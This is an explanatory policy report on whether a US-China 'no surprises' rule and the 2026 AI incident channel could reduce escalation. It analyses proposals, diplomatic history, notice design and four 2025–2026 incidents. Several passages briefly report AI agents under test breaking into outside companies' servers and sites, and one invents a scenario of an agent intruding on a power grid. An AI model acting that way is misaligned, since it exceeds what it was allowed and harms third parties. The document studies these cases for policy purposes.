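# Could a US-China "no surprises" rule reduce the risk of escalation in AI competition?

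## What a "no surprises" rule would require and how it might prevent escalation

A "no surprises" rule is a norm under which rival powers tell each other about developments that could alarm the other side, before or soon after they happen. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has been proposing one for artificial intelligence between the United States and China since 2022. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which would put part of the idea into practice. Whether the rule would make a conflict less likely depends on what each side has to disclose and how the other side interprets it.

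A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and for the largest models it takes very many specialised chips.

### Schmidt's proposal

Schmidt raised the idea on 22 July 2022 at the Aspen Security Forum, a yearly gathering of officials and security experts in Colorado. The event page for his panel, *A New Frontier* (Aspen Security Forum, 2022), lists him as chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. *Google’s former head says AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons* (Adam Smith, 2022) quoted him imagining talks with China on "some kind of treaty around AI surprises". His model was a "no surprise" rule on nuclear tests, which he dated to the 1950s and 60s. AI Business also quoted him saying that when somebody launches a missile, "for testing or whatever,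 they notify everyone".

He worried that mutual suspicion could spiral. In his account, Americans think of China as corrupt or Communist, the Chinese think of America as failing, and so each is ready to believe that the other is "up to something". If one side starts to arm, the other responds by arming too, even if neither wanted a fight. Fox News reported that he also complained of having looked for the person to call on the Chinese side about such an agreement, without finding them.

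In his Aspen remarks, Schmidt did not define what would count as an AI surprise. He was more specific in a later conversation at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. According to Patricia Jaworek, who directs its nuclear policy programme, he suggested starting with a "no-surprise" treaty under which nobody would test in secret, because the secrecy itself "could be detected and trigger a reaction". On this argument, even a harmless test could alarm a rival that discovered it had been hidden. The argument assumes that the rival has a decent chance of finding out, so it gives a government no reason to disclose tests that the rival could not detect.

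Schmidt stated the rule most clearly in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema. He wanted both countries to accept "a simple requirement" that whoever is about to train something "completely new on the AI frontier" must tell the other side. He again compared this to missile launches, which the nuclear powers track and acknowledge so that nobody will "jump to a conclusion" that they are under attack. He did not expect a formal treaty soon. The talks he had joined were "Track II", meaning informal and one step removed from government, and they had not yet moved beyond generalities.

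So the trigger for disclosure was a "surprise" at Aspen, a test at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a new kind of training in Noema. The last is awkward because only a model's developer can judge whether it is completely new, often only once the model exists. Schmidt himself warned, in Jaworek's account, about systems that pick up skills their developers neither taught nor anticipated. A developer cannot give advance notice of such skills, but it can disclose how large a training run will be, which is probably why more detailed proposals use size instead.

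Schmidt's later statements are mixed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper whose authors included Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, opposed a state-funded AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Fortune (2025) noted US policymakers were then considering. In Gizmodo's summary, the paper argued that rivals would respond with retaliation or sabotage, and that the United States should instead develop ways to disable threatening AI projects, such as cyberattacks. This view of the rivalry is much harsher than the one behind a notice rule, and it implies that a country might use the other's notices to choose targets. Yet in Shanghai that July, Schmidt again said that the two countries could reach an agreement so long as they shared a goal, according to Yicai Global's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*.

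### Advance notice, incident notice and the duty to answer

"No surprises" can mean at least three duties, and a government could accept any one of them without the others.

Advance notice covers planned acts, such as a training run, a test or the deployment of a finished model. The most concrete version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. An appendix describes how the two countries might reach such a treaty in stages, presented as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. At the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other beforehand about major training runs and deployments above an agreed size. They would also exchange confidential yearly disclosures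 on their most consequential systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not the algorithms or the models themselves. The stated purpose is to keep either side from misreading rapid progress as a sign of imminent aggression.

A size threshold is necessary because the draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This definition covers small adjustments to existing models as well as the giant runs that produce new ones, and no one wants a notice for every small adjustment. The draft doesn't set the threshold for notices. It would eventually ban training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which by its own figures a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform in under three hours. If the threshold for notices were near that level, a message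 sent after the run had started would hardly count as advance notice.

Incident notice covers unplanned events. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, according to a September 2026 account by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. If one of those sites had belonged to a Chinese ministry, a notice rule would have required Washington to tell Beijing promptly what had happened. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, proposed a channel for such messages in 2026. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Its examples include an autonomous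 system that malfunctions, a model that is stolen and spread, and a hijacked system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The two governments have published no definition of their own.

By that definition, a training run of any size is not an incident if it goes as planned. A channel for incidents could therefore work perfectly without ever carrying the message that Schmidt asked for in Noema.

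The duty to answer is the one that proposals cover in least detail. After a notice about an escaped model, the other government will want to know whether copies are still running, which networks they reached, and whether anyone instructed the model to attack. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, September 2026) comes closest to such a duty. It recommends "post-incident consultation and review" as one of four functions for a standing dialogue, alongside shared definitions, routine exchange of information and procedures for notices. Elmgren and Koh, however, want their channel to carry only technical facts, and they rule out attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. This makes sense as a way to keep the channel from becoming a venue for accusations, but it also excludes the question a frightened government would most want to ask, which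 is whether the other side caused the incident on purpose.

Questions matter for planned acts as well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a US-led effort to build AI that matches people in all areas, argues that if Washington paused its most advanced training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it should tell China and ideally supply verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the concern. A paused project may look much like one that has gone quiet to hide something, so China would have reason to ask for evidence if Washington only said it had stopped.

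### Confidence-building and arms control

None of these duties limits what either country may build. A "no surprises" rule would therefore be a confidence-building measure, which makes rivals more predictable to each other, rather than arms control, which restricts their weapons or forces. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the new US-China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which she describes as voluntary and non-binding. She writes that the arrangements would not restrain innovation or alter the balance of AI power, and that they include no means of enforcement or verification.

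The draft treaty contains both kinds of measure. At its second stage, a country that has sent its notice may train a model of any size. At the third, the two countries start negotiating a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and ways to check what each other's chips are doing.

Schmidt has argued for both limits on AI capabilities and a no-surprises rule. In a spring 2022 article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that rivals should explore such limits even as they compete. The no-surprises rule would require less. His use of the word "treaty" makes this slightly less clear, since treaties are binding and confidence-building measures usually are not, but even a binding promise to give notice would leave both sides free to build. That freedom makes the rule easier to agree on, but it also means that any safety benefit has to come from the rule's effect on what the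 other side believes and how quickly it acts.

### How a notice might prevent escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists classify it by intent. In accidental escalation, nobody ordered the act, as when an AI agent under test breaks into a foreign power grid without being told to. In inadvertent escalation, someone intends the act but doesn't realize that it crosses a line for the other side. For example, a company might start an enormous training run for commercial reasons, and a rival government might take it for a bid for military dominance. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to act knowing that the other side will see it as a step up.

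The case for a notice rule depends on a sequence of events, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a Chinese grid operator finds an intruder in its control systems and traces the connection to computers at an American AI company. The evidence fits a model that misbehaved during a test, but it fits equally well with a criminal who hijacked the model or a US government operation that used the company as cover.

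Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether to plan for an accident or an attack. They may lose the grid if they wrongly assume an accident, whereas the harm from wrongly assuming an attack comes later and falls partly on others. This gives them a reason to plan for an attack even when they think one is unlikely, and the mutual suspicion that Schmidt described at Aspen makes them more likely to do so.

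Officials would also be under pressure to act fast. An intruder that works at machine speed could do its damage within hours, and officials may fear losing any option they don't use immediately. At the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schmidt warned that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk". He was talking about decisions on nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to retaliate against a network.

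A notice from Washington at this point ("one of our companies has lost control of a model, these are the addresses it is using, we are shutting it down") could help by changing how Beijing interprets the event. The effect depends on how much more likely a government is to send such a notice after a real accident than as cover for a hostile operation. In an invented example, Chinese officials initially put the chance of a hostile operation at 20 per cent. They expect a government that has had a real accident to send a notice nine times in ten, and a hostile government to send the same notice three times in ten. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the notice lowers the chance of a hostile operation to about 8 per cent. If they expected a hostile government to send the notice just as often as an innocent one, they would have no reason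 to change their estimate.

On the same numbers, the chance of a hostile operation rises to about 64 per cent if no notice comes. Once the rule works well enough for officials to expect notices, they will also treat silence as evidence of hostility. That is useful if the silence does reflect hostility, but dangerous if a company's lawyers are merely holding up the notice.

A notice can also delay retaliation, even when the officials who receive it doubt it. If Washington says it will cut off the model by noon, Beijing can check whether the intrusion stops by then. Officials who want to wait can then defend waiting more easily to colleagues who want to retaliate, because it will show whether the notice was accurate. This only works if the message contains something Beijing can check and someone competent is available to answer follow-up questions, so much of the benefit depends on the neglected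 duty to answer.

Incident notices should help most with accidental escalation, because the sender can truthfully reassure the other side that nobody ordered the action. But the sender has to learn of the accident before the other side reacts. Advance notice is better suited to inadvertent escalation, because it lets the rival object before the sender crosses a line. If a government announces a large training run and gets an alarmed reply, it learns where the line is and can explain itself or change the plan.

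A "no surprises" rule would do little to prevent deliberate escalation, except when the decision to escalate rests on a false belief. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* advises Washington to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens force, up to nuclear strikes, because it believes the American project is close to a decisive strategic advantage. An attack for this reason would be preventive, made now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. A credible notice might dissuade the adversary if it is wrong about how close the project is, but an honest notice would confirm its fears if it is right.

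## The US-China AI incident channel agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incident notices. Its published terms are only a few words in each government's summary of a summit, and they don't cover advance notice of training runs. As of 6 December, there is no public sign that the channel is working.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after both governments had accepted that they should discuss the technology's risks. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, judged the outcomes "modest" in *Challenges and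 Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

One problem was that the delegations did not match. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. An incident channel could easily repeat this mistake, and a diplomat with no engineer to consult can do little with a notice about a malfunctioning model.

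In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would open a gap between China and Russia. Yet it didn't require either country to change its forces or tell the other anything. An incident channel requires more, so it would be surprising if the two governments settled its details in a few months.

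Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed at a summit to a dialogue between their governments, and that a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry discussed AI cooperation afterwards, on 19 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a narrower purpose to CNBC, saying he wanted to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor reported. Elmgren and Koh note that he expected discussions on a protocol to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

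Evidence from that summer counts against the claim that the two governments agreed on an AI "framework" in June 2026. On 21 July, Quartz (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had not commented publicly on the talks since confirming them after the May summit. In early September, Reuters, as relayed by the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), reported that talks planned for the middle of the month would be the first formal bilateral talks on AI of Trump's second term. China's Commerce Ministry then called the September exchange the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials may well have been in contact in June, and the Foreign Ministry did say that the two sides were communicating about AI, but this does not show that they had reached an agreement.

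### The September agreement

Bessent announced the US proposal in New York on 20 September, after a weekend of talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng and four days before Trump was due to meet Xi at the White House. He wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal excluded export controls on AI chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

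The Chinese side presented the exchange as part of the trade talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that follow-up work would also go through the trade consultation mechanism. State broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻) reported that He and Bessent had led the two sides.

The summit ended on Friday 25 September. In *Before the first AI crisis*, published that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) quotes the two relevant commitments in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.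 The governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same account from the Chinese side. It describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The obvious difference is what each side calls the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but Chinese officials kept calling it AI. On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking through the intergovernmental "AI" dialogue, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026).

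The name was probably chosen for branding rather than to define the channel's scope. Still, someone who reads only the American text could think the channel is only for systems far beyond human ability, which would exclude most of the incidents that anyone is likely to report. The two governments will have to agree on much harder definitions than this one.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The AI channel is presumably not meant to be a military line, since it appears as a separate item, although neither side has ruled this out.

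### Progress since the summit

The leaders seem to have parted without settling the details. A week later, on 3 October, Brown (2026) published an interview with Bessent under the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, which suggests that the US had not yet made the proposal. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it, the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported.

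In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and he confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, instead reported that Bessent hoped to build such a channel with China. Both reports imply that the channel did not yet exist.

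A week later, the November exchange still had no separate date, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting was warm but came amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

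Bessent told CNBC the next day that one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the commitment in two ways during the interview, once as applying to "any military decisions" and once as applying to launching a "major military operation". Under the second version, an AI system could presumably carry out a minor attack on its own. The difference matters a great deal in a cyber conflict, where an intrusion may look minor until it cuts off the power.

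The report of that interview does not mention the incident channel. As of 6 December, there is no public report that the dialogue due in November took place or that the channel opened. Either may have happened without an announcement, since governments don't publicize every meeting between officials. The two sides may also regard the Shenzhen summit as the November dialogue, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. The public record shows only that the United States and China have agreed to establish a channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

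### What the two governments have not settled

The two texts do not define an incident. Bessent has variously described incidents as those that could affect national security and as serious ones involving a country's own AI models. Suppose a criminal in a third country modifies a freely downloadable Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital. The attack involves a Chinese model, but the Chinese government may not know about it, and the developer no longer controls the copy. If only the country that made the model has to send notices, nobody would send one about this attack. If either government may report what it sees, the channel could help, but the two governments could also fill it with complaints about each other's models.

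The governments haven't named an operator either. The officials in charge of the talks so far, Bessent and He, deal mainly with the economy. They meet often and have their leaders' attention. But their trade talks also cover tariffs, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a channel that depended on those talks could suffer if they broke down. Their staffs also may not include anyone who can interpret a technical report about an escaped model at any hour.

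Bessent has spoken of swift notice, but neither government has published a deadline. A deadline would also need a starting point. A company might detect strange traffic on Monday, suspect its own model on Tuesday and confirm this on Thursday. A 24-hour deadline could then fall on Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday, depending on which event it ran from. Starting from a later event will make the notice more accurate but leave the other government guessing for longer.

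There is also no published procedure for what happens after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. He warned that one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

### How the channel could work

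The most useful public design for an incident channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Elmgren and Koh published it after the Beijing summit, several months before the governments agreed on a channel, as a preview of a longer study. Their definition of an AI incident, described in the previous section, excludes problems that develop slowly, such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy, because these need sustained repair rather than an urgent message.

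They argue that existing hotlines are poorly suited to AI incidents. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and Beijing has left hotlines unanswered in past crises. The people at either end also lack the expertise to interpret an AI incident and have no shared procedures for handling one.

Elmgren and Koh set out seven principles for a better channel, three of which are meant to make it easy to accept. The channel should be bilateral, because more members would bring more agendas. It should be voluntary and limited to communication, so that it gives neither side an advantage. It should also cover shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and theft by third parties, while other mechanisms deal with attacks that one state has clearly attributed to another.

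The remaining principles are meant to keep the channel operating. Civilian agencies should run it, since military contacts are especially likely to stop when relations worsen. Both governments should recognise it formally, with provisions for renewal and continued funding. They should also use it for routine, non-emergency exchanges, so that the staff know it works, and leave room to expand it later.

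Making notices voluntary makes each notice less reassuring, but it also makes silence less alarming. In the previous section's example, where an innocent government sent a notice nine times in ten, a notice cut the chance that an intrusion was hostile from 20 per cent to about 8, and silence raised it to about 64. If notices are voluntary and an innocent government sends one only half the time, a notice lowers the chance only to about 13 per cent, and silence raises it only to about 26. That may be the right trade-off in the first years, when a missing notice is more likely to reflect confusion than malice.

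Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The State Department already hosts the American end of a centre for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. For the Chinese end, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models and assesses their security before release. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead, so that messages would go directly to technical staff.

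These officials have not been running the talks. The White House and Beijing could still give the daily work to such agencies and leave Bessent and He to oversee it. Otherwise, the channel would have powerful sponsors but nobody suitable to answer it.

The design also has three tiers, which would determine when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. The preview does not describe the tiers, but it uses a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. The tiers may be divided in a similar way. Elmgren and Koh recommend a standard template for the notice, based on existing schemes for classifying AI incidents, such as the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

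The later proposal by Godek and Elmgren, in September 2026, would place the channel inside a standing dialogue with four functions, which would address most of the gaps in the official texts. Shared definitions would settle which incidents require a notice, and agreed procedures could settle who runs the channel and how soon a notice is due. Consultation after an incident would give each side a chance to ask questions, and regular exchanges of information would let officials on both sides get to know each other before an emergency. The two governments have already announced a dialogue alongside the channel, so they would not need a new institution as long as that dialogue meets.

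### A sample notice

An invented case shows what such a channel might carry. Suppose that thieves copy the weights, or parameters, of an American frontier model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Washington might send this message:

> **Urgent incident notice, 3 March, 14:20 UTC**
>
> At about 02:00 UTC on 2 March, intruders copied the weights of an advanced AI model from a US company, which discovered the theft at 09:30 today. We do not know who took the model or how many copies exist. In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial control software with little human help. At 12:10 today we found a copy running on rented servers in two other countries, and we have asked the hosting companies to shut it down. Neither the US government nor the company controls the stolen copies. We ask you to warn your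 power and water operators, confirm receipt of this notice and name a technical contact. Our technical desk will send network addresses and digital fingerprints of the stolen files by 15:00. We will send another update at 18:00 UTC, or sooner if the model attacks a network.

Most of this is factual, and Beijing could check some of it. Chinese engineers could look for the listed addresses in their network records. They could also search for the files by their fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it identifies only exact copies, so a thief could defeat the search by altering the files slightly.

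Beijing would care most about the sentence on who controls the copies. That sentence is also the hardest to check, and it comes close to the attribution that Elmgren and Koh want to exclude. But a notice without it would be much less reassuring. A reasonable compromise is to let the sender say it does not control the model, but not let either side accuse anyone else.

Washington would have reasons to hesitate before sending even this much. The message would reveal what the model can do and that an American company's security failed. Officials may also suspect that the thieves work for the Chinese government, in which case the message would let them learn what the victims know. Elmgren and Koh would send cases clearly attributed to a state elsewhere, but attribution is rarely clear on the first day of an investigation. Theft is an awkward example because the United States and China are already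 in dispute over accusations of AI theft, as Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A notice about a malfunction would be easier to send because it doesn't involve an unknown thief.

### Arguments for and against the channel

Supporters mostly argue that the channel takes little effort to maintain and that misunderstandings could do great harm. A text from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre in Beijing, warns that states could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation because they already distrust each other. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Elmgren and Koh see signs that both governments now have similar worries. They write that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have changed the Trump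 administration's approach to frontier AI, and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Similar worries on both sides also matter for bargaining. A common American concern is that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has done with other channels. Elmgren and Koh reply that a government is less likely to use the channel as leverage if it also needs the warnings. This is plausible, but it depends on both sides continuing to feel exposed. A government that became confident in its own defences would have less to lose by leaving the channel.

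Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That would suit a channel between rivals, although the sample notice shows that useful details are often sensitive too.

American critics are wary of what the United States might give up. Semafor reported that some sceptics think an AI dialogue with China could backfire, and the disagreement doesn't follow party lines. *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cautioned against trading lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains, though its warning was about the summit as a whole rather than the incident channel. The warning would fully apply if Washington relaxed chip controls in exchange for an alert line, but the proposal did not cover those controls. The US Commerce Department tightened them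 further in mid-November, before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up, and he said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails. He still agreed to the channel at that summit, which is consistent with his position because an incident notice does not stop a company from building anything. His objection would matter more if the talks moved on to advance notice or shared testing standards, which American companies could see as a first step towards limits.

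Chinese critics worry instead that the United States will decide what counts as a danger. On 3 September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS supported the talks but observed that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed items. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If Washington treated the release of a capable, freely downloadable Chinese model as an incident in itself, the channel would become another way to object to China's AI industry.

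The best reply is to define incidents by what has happened, as Elmgren and Koh do, rather than by what a model could do or who made it. Under their definition, using a powerful model in a large attack on a power grid is an incident, but releasing the model is not. China could also propose its own list. Its Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in AI governance. That would give other countries a say in the definitions, but a global negotiation would probably take far longer than a bilateral one.

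Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times before the September talks, expected them to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" while the United States refused to compromise on technology. So far this forecast has held up quite well. But a channel for accidents can be useful without penalties, because a government that has lost control of a model usually wants others to know that it did not order an attack. The channel does need capable staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that, without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

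## Four AI incidents a notice rule would have to handle

Four events between September 2025 and July 2026 gave Washington or Beijing information that the other might have wanted. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's model to spy. All four happened before the two governments agreed on a channel, so neither broke a promise by staying silent.

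There is no official definition of an incident, so the best available test is Elmgren and Koh's, which requires danger to life or property and a need for an urgent, large-scale response. Schmidt's test for advance notice is whether someone is about to train something completely new at the frontier.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported this on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The shipping journalist Schuler summarised the accounts of CNN's four sources in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

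An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot for intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the military's standard format, so they looked like any other intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

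Some retellings, including Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, add that the parts were on their way to Iran. But the passages of CNN's text reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) mention only a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

American officials knew about the mistake for months before the public did. It is less clear when Beijing found out. According to Huxiu, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson asked about the case said they were not aware of it. The crew may have noticed and reported the aircraft, but they could not have known that a chatbot was involved.

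An incident rule would not have helped when the danger was greatest, because commanders thought they were dealing with a smuggler and did not know there was an AI incident. Once they found the error, they called off the boarding, and nothing was left that needed an urgent response. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, Washington would probably have had nothing to report at either point. A broader rule covering near misses would have required Washington to send a message afterwards, but doing so would have revealed how close American forces had come to boarding a Chinese ship, and why, which few governments would volunteer to a rival.

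Asking Beijing before the boarding would have been more useful, and it was possible in principle. The telephone link between the two militaries was too slow, but Elmgren and Koh note that the governments also have ad hoc contacts through their embassies. Washington has agreements with some countries that register many merchant ships, including Liberia and Panama, under which it can ask them to confirm a ship's registration and allow a boarding. It has no such agreement with China, but an American diplomat could still have given the Chinese embassy the ship's name, said that Washington had information about controlled nuclear items on board, and asked for the loading documents and an inspection at the next port.

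Washington might not have believed the answer. In 1993 it accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing denied it, Washington did not believe the denial, and the ship waited at sea for weeks until an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam found none. A denial is weak evidence because a guilty government would issue one too. Documents and an inspection are much stronger evidence, but they take time, and commanders who think nuclear parts are about to reach their destination may not want to wait. They would also worry that asking would warn the smugglers and reveal how the United States had learned of the cargo.

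The best argument for asking Beijing first is that, whatever its answer, someone in Washington would have had to work out what the United States knew about the cargo, and how it knew, to write a precise question. Roughly the same check exposed the chatbot's mistake, but officials made it only just before the planned operation. A requirement to ask first might have prompted the check hours or days earlier. It might also have achieved nothing, if a busy official had simply copied the claim from a convincing report.

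Suppose instead that the boarding had gone ahead. Washington could then have sent a notice like this:

> At 04:10 UTC today our forces boarded a Chinese merchant ship, acting on intelligence that we now know to be wrong. An AI tool had misidentified the cargo. Our personnel have left the ship and nobody was hurt. The mistake was ours, and the ship is free to continue.

The notice would be accurate and humiliating. The humiliation should make it more credible, since governments rarely invent stories about their own incompetence, but blaming an AI could easily sound like an excuse. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington said that it had picked the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps, and Beijing rejected the explanation. Elmgren and Koh record that calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after that bombing.

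A notice rule would probably not have changed the outcome in this case, although a habit of asking first might have kept the US military from coming so close to boarding the ship. Better checking inside the US military would do more. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

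Huxiu suggests, based on the timing, that this episode led to the incident channel. By its dates, the New York talks took place two days after CNN's story appeared, and the agreement followed six days later. The essay concedes that neither government has connected the two. The timing is weak evidence, since Bessent was already talking about an AI protocol in May and the September talks were planned before the story came out. The story may have made it easier to win support for the proposal, but it can't have prompted the talks.

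### Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. The company said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This ability had come with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training.

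Anthropic said it had been discussing Mythos's abilities with US officials. As far as the public record shows, the Chinese government learned of the model from the announcement.

This was not an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because nothing malfunctioned and nobody had stolen or misused the model. It is much closer to what Schmidt had in mind, but it shows how hard his rule would be to apply. Before training started, Washington could have told Beijing that an American company was about to begin a very large run. But that would have been true of several companies, and Beijing would have learned nothing about software flaws. Anthropic discovered the alarming fact only when it tested the model, so a useful notice would have had to come between the tests and the announcement.

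Such a notice could have described in general terms what the model could do, who would get access and when, and how the finders would report flaws in software that Chinese organisations also use. The plan for reporting flaws would probably have mattered most to Beijing, because Chinese banks and power companies run some of the same software as American ones, and the launch partners that Anthropic named were American. Beijing could have seen a restricted release meant to protect the world's software as a head start for the United States. Washington could have promised that its intelligence agencies would not exploit the flaws before fixes were ready, but Beijing could not have checked that promise, and Washington might not have wanted to make it.

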